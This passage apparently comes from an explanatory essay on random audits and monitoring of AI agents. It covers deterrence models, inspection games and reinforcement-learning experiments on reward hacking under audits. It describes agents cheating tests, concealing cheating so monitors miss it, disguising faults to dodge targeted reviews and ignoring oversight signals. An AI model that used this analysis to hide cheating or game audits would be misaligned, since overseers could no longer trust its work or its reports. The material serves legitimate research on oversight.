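where each gap is the average for selected bookings minus the average for the others. The 95% confidence set contains every value of b for which this statistic lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Its error rate is correct whatever the strength of the instrument.

If the notified bookings succeed 4 points more often, the Wald ratio is 40 points and the ordinary interval runs from roughly −60 to +140. The Anderson–Rubin interval runs from about −65 to +190, assuming that double-checking and success are otherwise unrelated. Both intervals are too wide to be useful to the company, but the Anderson–Rubin interval keeps its stated coverage even when ρ is extreme.

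When F is below about 4, the Anderson–Rubin interval is infinitely long. It should be, because the data cannot rule out a first stage of zero, and if the draw doesn't change the treatment, arbitrarily large treatment effects can fit the data. Any method that always gives a finite interval will in some cases produce intervals that contain the true effect less often than the stated confidence level.

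Andrews and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Rubin test for every study with a single instrument, because it has little downside when the instrument is strong. In published results with an F above 50, its intervals were practically the same length as the ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues note in *Supplementary Material for "Valid t-ratio Inference for IV"* that tF intervals are shorter on average than Anderson–Rubin intervals when both are finite. But Li (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models*, found that Anderson–Rubin intervals were usually shorter on published data. Both can be true, since a few enormous Anderson–Rubin intervals can dominate the average.

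For b = 0, the test simply asks whether selection changed the success rate, which is the intention-to-treat comparison.

None of this corrects for a failure of exclusion. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (2026) extends the method to draws that may have a direct effect on the outcome, if researchers can set a limit on the size of that effect. The extended test rejects a value of b only if no direct effect within the limit could reconcile that value with the data. Because a small first stage magnifies direct effects, the interval can stay wide even with unlimited data.

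### Sampling without a first stage

A company that only wants to find faults, or to count them, can use the draw as a sampling rule and has no first stage to worry about. The cost then depends on how rare the faults are. If a fraction q of actions are faulty, the chance that m random reviews include no faulty action is (1 − q)^m. Setting this to 5% gives

m ≈ 3 / q.

About 300 reviews therefore give a 95% chance of catching at least one case of a fault that affects 1% of actions. For a fault that affects one action in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 reviews for the same chance. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every fault. If reviewers miss half of them, the company needs twice as many reviews.

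Measuring a fault rate takes more work than finding one example. To estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the company would need about 9,500 reviews.

How much random reviews reveal about a system depends on the number of reviews, not the fraction of actions reviewed. Three hundred reviews are about as informative for ten million bookings as for ten thousand, so a very low review probability can work for a very busy system. At Christiano's probability of 0.001%, 30,000 reviews take about 3 billion actions, which would take 3,000 years for a company that handles a million bookings a year. The company would get about ten reviews in its first year, and if all of them were fine, it could rule out only fault rates above about 26%.

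Additional automatic scores cannot replace these reviews. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the record of a training run that relies on an imperfect checker has the same statistical distribution whether or not the responses the checker accepts contain errors.

### An agent that stops responding

The company controls n and p, but the first stage depends partly on how strongly the assistant responds to notices. If the assistant pays less attention to them, the instrument weakens even though the coin flip is still random. The instrument's strength is proportional to the square of the assistant's response.

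| Increase in double-checking after a notice | F | Standard error | Bookings needed for an interval of ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 | 0.5 | 1 million |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 1 | 4 million |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 million |

This can happen without the agent intending it. If double-checking takes time and earns no reward, ordinary training will tend to remove it, and the company will lose the ability to measure its effect.

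Successful training can also bring the first stage close to zero. An assistant that learns to double-check 95% of details on every booking, with or without a notice, has about the same first stage as one that ignores notices and always double-checks 40%. The company can tell these two apart by how much they double-check, as long as the assistant can't fake it.

A weak instrument is harder to interpret when the treatment is an overseer's correction. Overseers might correct 10% of the selected bookings at first and only 1% after more training. The correction rate would fall in the same way whether the assistant was making fewer mistakes or hiding them better, so the company would have to compare the airline's records to see whether bookings really improved.

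F can also stay high while the signal disappears. McKenzie points out that low take-up reduces statistical power less if the people who take part are the ones who benefit most. In a calculation based on the financial education trial, the chance of detecting the effect fell from 99.7% to 64.7% when take-up fell from 100% to 50%, but only to 90.4% if people sorted themselves perfectly by how much they would gain. An agent could do the opposite and respond to notices only on bookings where double-checking makes no difference, like the agent that followed only trivial corrections. The first stage would still be 0.1 and F would still be 11, but the gap in success between the two groups would be zero, and a company that monitored only F would not notice.

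### Unequal chances of review

When reviews are scarce, a company can catch more faults by concentrating them where faults seem likely. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 bookings are faulty, and 90 of those are among 1,000 that look risky. If the company can review only 300 bookings, a uniform lottery would find about three faults. Drawing 200 at random from the risky-looking bookings and 100 from the rest would find about 18.

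If the company uses inverse-propensity weighting, the standard error of its estimate of the overall fault rate also falls, from 0.57 to 0.36 percentage points. This improvement depends on the faults being where the company expects them.

But the draw is no longer independent of what the agent sees. A risky-looking booking has a 20% chance of review, and an ordinary-looking one about 1.1%. An agent that works this out can choose to cut corners only on bookings that look ordinary, or make its faulty bookings look ordinary.

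| | Uniform lottery | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, if 90 of the 100 look risky | 3 | 18 |
| Faults found, if all 100 look ordinary | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of finding none, if all 100 look ordinary | 5% | 33% |
| Standard error of the fault rate, if all 100 look ordinary | 0.57 points | 0.94 points |

The weighted estimate is still correct on average after the agent adapts, but it is much noisier. A third of the time, the company would find no faults and might conclude that the problem had gone away.

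If training penalizes the faults that reviewers find, it penalizes faults in risky-looking bookings about 18 times as often as faults elsewhere. The behaviour that survives will therefore tend to look ordinary, even if the agent never reasons about the lottery. Keeping the probabilities secret does not prevent this, because the penalties still reflect them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested unequal audits during training in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained language models on programming problems with a quick test that the models could cheat. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the researchers prioritized auditing problems where few answers passed the test. This suppressed cheating with about half as many audits as random selection. But when they gave a detected cheat only the ordinary reward for failure, rather than a larger penalty, cheating spread to problems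 outside the group they were auditing. Training would reinforce unaudited cheating whether or not the model had inferred the auditing rule, so this spread does not show that it had.

A sensible compromise is to assign some reviews by uniform lottery and the rest to suspicious cases. If the company drew half of its 300 reviews uniformly, no disguise could reduce a booking's chance of review below 1.5%. The company would find several times as many faults as with a fully uniform lottery while the faults still looked risky, and half as many in the worst case.

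## Deterrence and adaptation to a known rate of checks

An agent that cannot predict any single review can still adapt to how often reviews happen. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of thinking to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who treated crime as a calculation in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Agarwal and colleagues apply the same calculation to AI training.

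### When misconduct stops paying

Let g be what an agent gains from misconduct, q the chance that an overseer detects it, and L the reward the agent then loses. Misconduct stops paying when

q × L > g.

Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 for a booking, or −1 if a review finds a false confirmation. Lying also saves the assistant effort worth 0.5, a benefit it keeps even if caught. The loss L from being caught is 2, so lying leaves the assistant worse off on average once the chance of detection exceeds 25%. If overseers review only 1% of bookings, L has to exceed 50 to deter lying, and at Christiano's rate of 0.001% it has to exceed 50,000.

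In the earlier example, unreviewed bookings earned nothing, so the review rate cancelled out and random review left the ranking of actions unchanged. Here, unreviewed bookings earn the full reward, perhaps because the user's thumbs-up counts unless a review contradicts it, and the rate matters a great deal.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they review a share p of bookings, and condemn a share t of the false confirmations they see and a share f of the honest work, the condition becomes

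p × (t − f) × L > g.

With t at 90% and f at 10%, the required review rate rises from 25% to about 31%. The overseers described earlier approved 90% of false confirmations and only 30% of honest error reports, so their t is 10%, their f is 70%, and the left-hand side is negative. With these overseers, more reviews or harsher penalties would push the assistant further towards lying.

### Auditors with incentives of their own

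So far the company has fixed the review rate. In an *inspection game*, an auditor chooses the rate and is penalized for each audit. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, a *solver* produces answers and the auditor decides whether to check them. The solver's rewards work as above. The auditor earns a reward for each catch and may receive an extra penalty for a false alarm.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the auditor never checks, the solver misbehaves, which makes checking worthwhile. If the auditor always checks, the solver behaves, and checking becomes a waste. The only equilibrium is *mixed*: both sides randomize, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. These rates are

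audit rate = g / L

good conduct = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

Say the auditor earns 1 for a catch, pays 0.2 for each audit and pays nothing extra for false alarms.

| Change | Audit rate | Good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 80% |
| Penalty of −4 instead of −1 | 10% | 80% |
| Auditor earns 2 per catch instead of 1 | 25% | 90% |

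The harsher penalty raises L from 2 to 5, so the audit rate falls to 0.5 / 5, or 10%, but conduct does not improve. At the old audit rate, the new penalty would stop all misconduct, but then the auditor would find nothing and audit less until misconduct was worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues take this *paradox of penalties* from older work on inspection games. They also cite laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment reduced inspection, though offenders responded to the harsher punishment more than the equilibrium predicts.

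The paradox depends on an auditor who is free to cut back on reviews. If the company instead commits to reviewing a random 20% of bookings, a penalty of −1 is too weak, because 0.2 × 2 is less than 0.5, but a penalty of −4 is strong enough, because 0.2 × 5 is 1, which is more. I think the best argument for a lottery as a deterrent is that it keeps selecting bookings even when reviewers have found nothing for months.

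Keeping that commitment is hard because reviewers may get bored and skim. Agarwal and colleagues mention a result by the economist David Rahman that suggests occasionally testing the monitor with deliberate violations. The company could slip known false confirmations into the review queue.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model. One copy, the solver, wrote code or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined. Training alternated between the two for 80 rounds. After each round, a program measured how well the pair did on held-out problems and chose one of eight preset reward schemes for the next round.

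They compared this with training the solver alone and with training both models under fixed rewards. A *hallucination* here means submitted code that fails the benchmark's tests, counted as a share of all samples.

| Training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
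| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

The drop from 59.8% to 28.6% is the 52% reduction that the paper reports. Each method had only one training run.

Much of the improvement came from declining to answer, which is easy to teach. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining did so 97.5% of the time and hallucinated in 1% of samples. The adaptive solver was more selective. When forced to answer every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% overall. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the adaptive solver hallucinated in 57% of cases, compared with 84% for the right-or-wrong baseline, but it also solved fewer problems.

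Partway through the run with fixed default rewards, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of answers. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by the inspection game, in which auditing was no longer worthwhile once correct answers became common. I doubt that this is the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's samples were still wrong at the end. Under these rewards, the auditor lost nothing by declining to test a wrong answer but lost 2 points for an invalid test, which may be enough to explain why it stopped testing. When the auditor didn't test, a wrong answer earned the solver 0.1, the same as declining to answer, so nothing deterred it from guessing.

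This auditor was a trained model, but Agarwal and colleagues also propose a random backstop, which they have not tested. A judge would examine every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, chosen after both models have acted. If the judge found an error that the auditor had missed, both models could lose reward. An auditor could then no longer hide errors simply by not flagging them. They add that this guarantees only some chance of exposure, and that chance multiplied by the loss must still exceed the gain.

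### Penalties that favour concealment

The deterrence condition treats the chance of detection as given, but an agent may be able to lower it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models what happens when developers penalize the misconduct that a monitor detects. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, compares this to selection, where a penalty removes the variants that the monitor detects and leaves the others to spread.

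In each task, the agent works honestly, cheats openly, cheats in a concealed way or reports that the task is impossible. "Concealed" means only that the monitor detects the cheating less often, whatever the reason. Training makes an action more common whenever it pays more than the average. Hochberg's main example uses these illustrative values, which do not come from data:

- 30% of tasks have no honest solution.
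- Success earns 1. Honest work costs 0.05, cheating costs 0.01, and concealment costs another 0.02.
- The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, and a detected cheat earns no reward.

Concealed cheating yields more than open cheating whenever concealment lowers the detection rate by more than it subtracts from the reward. Here it lowers the rate by 0.8 and subtracts 0.02. Concealed cheating yields 1 − 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.87. Honest work yields 0.95 on a solvable task, so the penalty makes honesty the better choice there. On an impossible task honest work yields nothing, so concealed cheating yields more unless the monitor detects at least 97% of it.

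An agent is often unsure whether it can solve a task. With these numbers, it does best to cheat covertly whenever it estimates more than about an 8% chance that the task is impossible.

Hochberg's formulas also allow for a penalty that applies only some of the time, so they can describe overseers who review a random share of tasks:

| Share reviewed | Open cheating pays | Concealed cheating pays | Best on solvable tasks | Best on impossible tasks |
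|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.97 | Open cheating | Open cheating |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.96 | Concealed cheating | Concealed cheating |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.92 | Honest work | Concealed cheating |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.87 | Honest work | Concealed cheating |

Between review rates of 2.5% and 20%, concealed cheating is the best choice on every task. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% would therefore make this agent's cheating harder to find without making the agent more honest. A reviewer would notice one case in ten instead of nine in ten.

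A fine on top of the lost reward would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward to stop concealed cheating on impossible tasks, or 17.4 times if the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes. No fine is large enough if the monitor flags honest work as often as concealed cheating.

### Independent monitors and honest reports

After the penalty, the training monitor in Hochberg's example flags 3% of episodes, down from 29%. The developer would probably call that a success, though the agent is cheating covertly in 30% of episodes. A second monitor, which detects 60% of concealed cheating, flags 18%. The expected gap between the two is

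(0.6 − 0.1) × 0.3 = 0.15.

An audit of about 50 episodes has an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. If the second monitor detects only 30% of concealed cheating, the audit needs about 175 episodes for the same chance.

The second monitor has to be independent, meaning that developers don't use it in training or to choose between versions of the model. Otherwise selection will favour cheating that it misses too. The comparison also assumes that the monitors are equally good at detecting open cheating and never flag honest behaviour as cheating. Even then, a gap between their results can reveal hidden cheating but the absence of one can't rule it out, because both monitors may miss the cheating equally often.

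Random review could supply such a monitor. The company would send some of the selected bookings to careful reviewers and never use their verdicts in training. These reviews would not deter the agent, since it would lose nothing by failing them. Hochberg reports that OpenAI already makes a similar tradeoff by leaving rewards unchanged on training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalizing them might teach models to hide their misalignment.

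In the model, developers can also repair the flaw that cheating exploits. Cheating then earns nothing even if no one detects it, so concealing it has no advantage. Another option is to reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and to check a random share of those reports.

If a correct report that a task is impossible earns 1, it earns more than concealed cheating, which earns 0.87. With 20% of reports checked, a false report on a solvable task earns 0.8 on average, which is less than honest work earns. But an agent that thinks the chance of impossibility is between 8% and 35% still does best by cheating covertly, because the checks make reporting too risky. Checking only 14% of reports removes this incentive to cheat, while checking fewer encourages false reports. To calculate the 14%, the developer would need to know how often the monitor misses concealed cheating,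 and the developer can't learn that from the monitor's flags.

The order in which the penalty and the reward for reports are introduced also matters. Hochberg simulated a small neural network that used the same parameters for every task. When the penalty and the reward started together, the network was still cheating covertly after 8,000 updates in 50 of 100 runs. When the reward started first, the network ended up reporting in 98 of 100 runs.

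Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the model fits the training of real language models, and the paper's own data offer it little support. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models wrote code and lost reward if a detector found signs of deception. A large gap between passing the visible test and passing all the tests suggests cheating. Such gaps appeared in 53% of runs with the weakest penalty, 34% with the middle one and 14% with the strongest, compared with 72% of 29 runs with no penalty. A small gap can also mean that the code failed both kinds of test, so the drop in cheating under stronger penalties may be smaller than it looks.

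### Audits of villages, fish stalls and drivers

The evidence on how people respond to audits is much better. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told a random group of villages that auditors would certainly check theirs.

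To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and surveyors to check local prices and wages. On average, 24% of reported spending was missing. Guaranteeing an audit cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in the audited villages.

Officials who were certain to be audited were evidently still far from certain to be punished. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved theft, and prosecutions were rare. The main sanction was shame, since the auditors read their findings at an open village meeting. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which Olken takes as a hint that one kind of corruption replaced another.

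*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) separates the effect of how predictable checks are from the effect of how many there are. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, each September while it breeds. The researchers randomly assigned groups of street-market vendors to inspections, with a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings, for selling hake. Some groups got visits on a regular schedule, while others got the same number per week on randomly chosen days. Mystery shoppers then tried to buy hake.

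Unpredictable visits lowered the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points. Predictable visits lowered it by 6 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Vendors moved between markets during the week and sold more hake at markets and on days that inspectors had not visited. That last comparison is weaker evidence because the inspectors chose which markets to visit.

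Two visits a week lowered sales by 7 points, compared with 16 points for one visit, though this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the smaller effect with a model that adds learning to the deterrence condition. In the model, each visit raises a vendor's estimate of the chance of another, but it also teaches the vendor what inspectors overlook. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake hid it or passed it off as frozen stock from before the ban. Shoppers found neither practice in uninspected markets far from the inspected ones.

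In an experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan, researchers randomly assigned 123 of 183 police stations to run checkpoints against drunk driving (J-PAL, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*). Some stations kept their checkpoints at the single best location, and others rotated them among three locations. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) found that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect.

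Drivers had learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The registry entry for the same trial, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, 2017), estimates that the best policy would put half of all checks on roads where police expected less crime. That is close to the earlier compromise of drawing half of the reviews uniformly and using the other half on suspicious cases.

### What carries over to trained models

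The gap between an audit and a penalty surely carries over. A company that reviews every booking but recognizes few of the false confirmations is in the same position as Olken's auditors. The need to measure results separately from enforcement surely carries over too. In Chile, inspections alone reduced openly displayed hake by 18 points but all hake sales by only 13, and the drop in all sales was not statistically significant. A regulator who counted only the fish on display would have overestimated the effect.

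Threats carry over to AI training much less well. The officials in Olken's study knew about the audit before they had spent anything. Training changes a model through rewards it has already received, and Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in that sense. A model that reads about reviews in its instructions may respond to the warning, but training can't change the model through a penalty until the penalty is applied.

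With rare reviews, it may never arrive. At a review rate of 0.001%, a loss of 60,000 satisfies the deterrence condition in the first example. Yet if the assistant makes 50,000 false confirmations during training, there is a 61% chance that nobody reviews any of them, and training will have rewarded every one. If a penalty does arrive, an update of that size could wreck the model, and developers usually rescale or cap rewards to prevent such updates. (Group-relative methods, which score several answers to the same problem against one another, have audit thresholds of their own.)

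Developers have an advantage over governments because they often control the gain from cheating as well as the penalty. A developer can often repair a faulty test so that cheating on it earns nothing, whereas Olken could not make stolen money worthless to the officials who took it.

Lessons also spread differently among vendors than among copies of a model. In Chile, about 4% of vendors in uninspected markets near inspected ones hid or "froze" their hake, compared with none farther away, so news of the inspections spread a little. When a developer updates a model, every copy that runs the new version has whatever was learned in the update, including any behaviour that reviewers failed to notice. A model also has more chances to learn what reviewers can see, since it may go through millions of tasks in training and every penalized review is another example, while the vendors had a month to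 learn the inspectors' habits.

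## Random audits in reinforcement learning experiments

In autumn 2026, two research groups published experiments that trained language models while auditing a random share of their answers. A quick automatic check scored every answer, and a reliable check examined only some of the answers that passed. A developer might, for example, run a few tests on every program a model writes and the full test suite on a third of the programs that pass. Both groups used the random draw only to choose which answers to audit, not as an instrument.

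Unlike audits, the cheap check's scores cannot show which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues also prove that, as a result, no training rule based only on those scores can guarantee to remove wrong answers while keeping correct ones. This includes rules that take the common precaution of penalizing a model for moving far from its starting point.

They also found, in a small simulation where the check accepted two-thirds of the answers at first, that the outcome depended on how many of those accepted answers were wrong. When 10% were wrong at the start, correct answers became more common throughout training. At 30%, correct answers became more common and then rarer. At 50%, they became rarer from the beginning. The reward kept rising in all three cases.

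### How group-relative training scores answers

Both groups used *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and training compares them with one another. As *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) explains, the group's average reward serves as the baseline, so developers do not need a separate "critic" model. An answer with reward r has the *advantage*

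A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Some versions do not divide by the standard deviation, which is important for random audits.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers, and each gets a reward of 3.5 if it passes and 0.5 if it fails. If four pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.68. If 12 pass, each passing answer has an advantage of only 0.56. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

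### Random audits against targeted ones

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues compared audit rules on two coding tasks. A *hack* is an answer that passes the basic check but would fail the reliable one. In LeetCode, a set of programming problems, the model could hack by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests. In Countdown-Code, it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could hack by changing the target in its solution file.

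Li and colleagues used Qwen3-4B (about 4 billion parameters) for LeetCode and Qwen2.5-3B (about 3 billion) for Countdown-Code. They first trained each model without audits until about a quarter of its answers were hacks. They then trained it for another 40 steps under different audit rules, with an audit budget of 33% of the passing answers in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. They ran the reliable check on every answer to measure the hack rate, but training used only the verdicts from audits. They registered each comparison and its decision rule in advance, and ran the main comparisons with three random seeds.

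In most runs, a caught hack earned a *reflected* reward, which is as far below the reward for failure as the reward for passing is above it. If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, a caught hack earns 2b − a. In LeetCode, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure earns 0.5, so a caught hack earns 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5.

| Audit rule in LeetCode | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| No audits (one run) | 53% |
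| Random single answers, 33% of passes | 46–56% |
| Random whole groups, 33% of passes | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first, 33% of passes | 0.0–0.2% |
| Every passing answer | 0.0% |

Random audits hardly helped, while the targeted rule nearly eliminated hacks within about ten steps. The targeted rule used only about half as many checks because the budget was a share of the passing answers, and fewer answers passed once the model stopped cheating.

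These hack rates understate the difference, because a program that solves the problem counts as correct even if it also contains its own test function. Under random group audits, 84% to 95% of answers in the last ten steps contained such a function, compared with less than 0.4% under the targeted rule. On problems kept out of training, the randomly audited models included one almost every time, whether or not they needed it. Hacks made up 2% of their answers on the easiest third of these problems and 32% on the hardest third, where their programs more often failed the real tests.

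Countdown-Code gave a similar result in a single run. Random group audits used 69% more checks than the targeted rule but left hacks at 50%, compared with 0.1% under the targeted rule. The randomly audited model's solve rate on held-out problems was also 5.3 percentage points lower.

### Why auditing a third was too little

The arithmetic is simplest in a group where every passing answer is a hack. Without an audit, each hack has some positive advantage A. An audit of the whole group changes each hack's reward from a to 2b − a and leaves the failures at b. This reflects all the rewards about b, so every advantage changes sign and each hack now has −A. If the draw selects the group with probability p, a hack's expected advantage is

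(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

At p = 0.33, this is 0.34 × A. The audits removed two-thirds of the push towards cheating, but the remaining third still made cheating more common. Random audits start to discourage cheating in such groups only when they cover more than half of them.

The threshold is lower if the group also contains correct answers, because the reflected reward is further below the average. In a group of 16 with four hacks, four correct answers and eight failures, the threshold is about 41%, still more than a third.

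Under the deterrence condition, a harsher penalty can make up for rare audits, but dividing by the standard deviation limits this. In a group where all the passes are hacks, a harsher penalty also raises the standard deviation, so each hack's normalized advantage is again −A, however large the penalty. In any group of K answers, no normalized advantage can fall below −(K − 1) / √K, which is −3.75 for a group of 16.

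Li and colleagues tried a penalty of −11.5 in LeetCode while auditing 10% of passing answers, starting with the groups with the fewest passes. Hacks fell to about 2% of answers but rose to 10% by the end of the run. When the researchers continued training with a fresh optimizer, hacks reached 45% within ten steps.

The same penalty helped more with random audits of single answers at a 40% rate. It suppressed hacks in one run, but in another they rose again to 13.7%. A very low reward for one caught hack inflates the standard deviation of the whole group's rewards, which reduces the advantages of uncaught hacks.

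Treating a caught hack as an ordinary failure is a weaker deterrent than a reflected reward. If all the passing answers in an audited group are hacks, every answer gets the same reward and every advantage is zero. The expected advantage of a hack is therefore (1 − p) × A, which stays positive at any audit rate p below 100%. Even when Li and colleagues audited every passing answer this way, hacks made up 21%, 1% and 8% of answers late in training in three runs. One likely reason is that correct programs containing their own test function still earned the full reward, which kept reinforcing the habit of writing one.

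### Where a check has the most effect

The targeted rule audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, until the budget runs out. A hack has a larger advantage when few other answers in its group pass, so catching it there reverses a stronger training signal in its favor.

Suppose a batch contains five groups of 16 answers, and none of the answers is correct. Three groups have four hacks each and two have 12 each, so 36 answers pass. The budget allows 12 checks for those 36 answers.

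| Audit rule | Sum of all the hacks' advantages |
|---|---|
| No audits | +33.5 |
| Each group audited with probability one third | +11.2 |
| The three groups with four hacks each | −6.7 |

Both audit rules use 12 checks on average, but only the targeted one makes the total negative.

The targeted checks were also more likely to find a hack. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found one, compared with 44% to 46% of the checks in randomly chosen groups.

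Li and colleagues prove that auditing groups with the fewest passes first is the best order if a check is worth no more in groups with more passes. The proof covers rules that audit whole groups, depend only on pass counts and use a fixed penalty. They also calculated a version of the sum in the table at the start of each run to predict whether hacks would die out. Its sign was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 they had registered in advance. Its size was a poor guide to how well a rule would perform. They designed a rule that made the sum more negative than the targeted rule did, but the new rule performed worse in training.

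### Weighting by the chance of an audit

A developer who audits at random can allow for the missed hacks with inverse-propensity weighting. Applied to rewards, it means that a caught hack earns

a + (c − a) / p,

where c is the reward it would get under a full audit. In Countdown-Code, a is 1.2, c is −0.8 and p is 0.28, so a caught hack earns 1.2 − 2 / 0.28 = −5.94. Hacks that escape still earn 1.2. The average is 0.72 × 1.2 + 0.28 × (−5.94) = −0.8, the same as if the developer had audited every passing answer.

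If an advantage is just the reward minus the group's average, the expected advantages also match those of a full audit, because subtraction preserves averages. Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this match, because the standard deviation depends on which hacks the random audit catches.

Li and colleagues give the example of a group of eight with four hacks and four honest failures, where the draw catches one hack:

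| Answer | Advantage under a full audit | Advantage with weighting, one hack caught |
|---|---|---|
| Caught hack | −0.94 | −2.42 |
| Each uncaught hack | none escape | +0.59 |
| Each honest failure | +0.94 | +0.17 |

The reward of −5.94 is so far from the others that it greatly increases the standard deviation. The caught hack's advantage therefore falls only to −2.42, and the three hacks that escaped still do better than the honest failures. The sum of the hacks' advantages, divided by the group size of eight, averages +0.016 over all possible draws, compared with −0.468 under a full audit and +0.468 with no audit. Weighting has removed nearly all the push towards cheating in this group but has not created a push against it. As audits become rarer, the result approaches that of no audits.

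The training runs by Li and colleagues followed this pattern. With weighted audits, hacks remained at 19% in the one run that used normalization, while late hacks stayed below 1% in all three runs without it.

But the models trained with weighted audits solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer held-out problems than models trained with the targeted rule, although the two methods used about the same number of checks. With only three seeds, this difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Some answers were cut off at the length limit, but when Li and colleagues let the models continue 1,779 of these answers from the two methods, only nine became correct. Normalization doesn't explain the gap either, because the targeted rule's lead grew in the two runs where the researchers tested it without normalization.

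### Correcting whole groups

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman developed a different correction in *Audit the group, not the patch*, a blog post from October 2026 that Li and colleagues describe. The draw selects a whole group with probability q, and the developer corrects the advantages after normalizing them:

corrected advantage = A(cheap) + (Z / q) × (A(full) − A(cheap)).

A(cheap) is the advantage based on the cheap check, A(full) is the advantage after a full audit, and Z is 1 if the draw selects the group and 0 otherwise. Z / q averages 1, so the corrected advantage averages A(full). This still holds with normalization, because the developer normalizes before dividing by q.

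The corrected advantage is right on average but noisy. In the group of eight, a hack has an advantage of 0.94 under the basic check and −0.94 after a full audit. With an audit probability of q = 0.28, its corrected advantage is 0.94 in 72% of draws and about −5.7 in the other 28%. The average is −0.94, the same as after a full audit, but the standard deviation is 3.0.

Sakib and co-authors calculated how noisy such estimates are for stored attempts at software tasks, without training a model. To reduce the noise, they concentrated audits on groups with more passes, the opposite of the targeted rule. They wanted an accurate estimate of what a full audit would find, while Li and colleagues wanted to stop the model from learning to cheat.

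Li and colleagues then trained models with the group correction, giving every group the same chance of an audit. In Countdown-Code, this reduced hacks to between 0.4% and 2.2% of late answers, but the models solved 8.0 to 11.5 points fewer held-out problems than under the targeted rule. With a full audit, accuracy stayed within about two points of the targeted rule. The random correction has the same expected update as a full audit, so its loss of accuracy must come from noise and from how it spread the audits over the groups. Li and colleagues could not tell which part of the randomness caused the loss.

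Random audits worked better when checks were very scarce. In LeetCode with a 10% audit budget, the targeted rule failed in both runs and left hacks at 40% and 45%, because the corrections in a few groups could not outweigh the reward for cheating in all the others. The group correction left hacks below 1% in its only run at this budget, because it makes each correction larger as audits become rarer. The targeted rule also succeeded in one run where the researchers multiplied its corrections by 3.1, so the strength of the correction probably mattered more here than the choice of groups.

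### A task where random audits worked

Moya and colleagues had much more success with random audits on a simpler task. Their model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table. The basic check covered only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and at least one error before it, so copying the hint was a hack. At the start, 30.5% of the answers were correct and 39.1% were hacks.

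After 20 rounds of training without audits, the routine check accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When Moya and colleagues audited every accepted answer and corrected the training accordingly, 97.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct, with an average of 72 audits per run. These results are averages over five seeds.

The method doesn't change the rewards, but adds a second update after each ordinary one. It uses the hacks found in audits to estimate which change to the model would make hacks more likely. It then removes the part of this change that would affect how often the routine check accepts answers, and moves the model in the opposite direction to what remains. A version without the removal step ended up about equally accurate but improved more slowly at first.

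Moya and colleagues made the second update at least as large as the ordinary one. They divided each audited hack's contribution by the chance of an audit, then rescaled the whole correction to a set length, so auditing fewer answers made its direction noisier but did not make it smaller. Under the fixed penalty in the LeetCode experiment, fewer audits did make the expected correction smaller, which is why auditing a random third of answers could fail there while a quarter was enough in Moya and colleagues' experiment.

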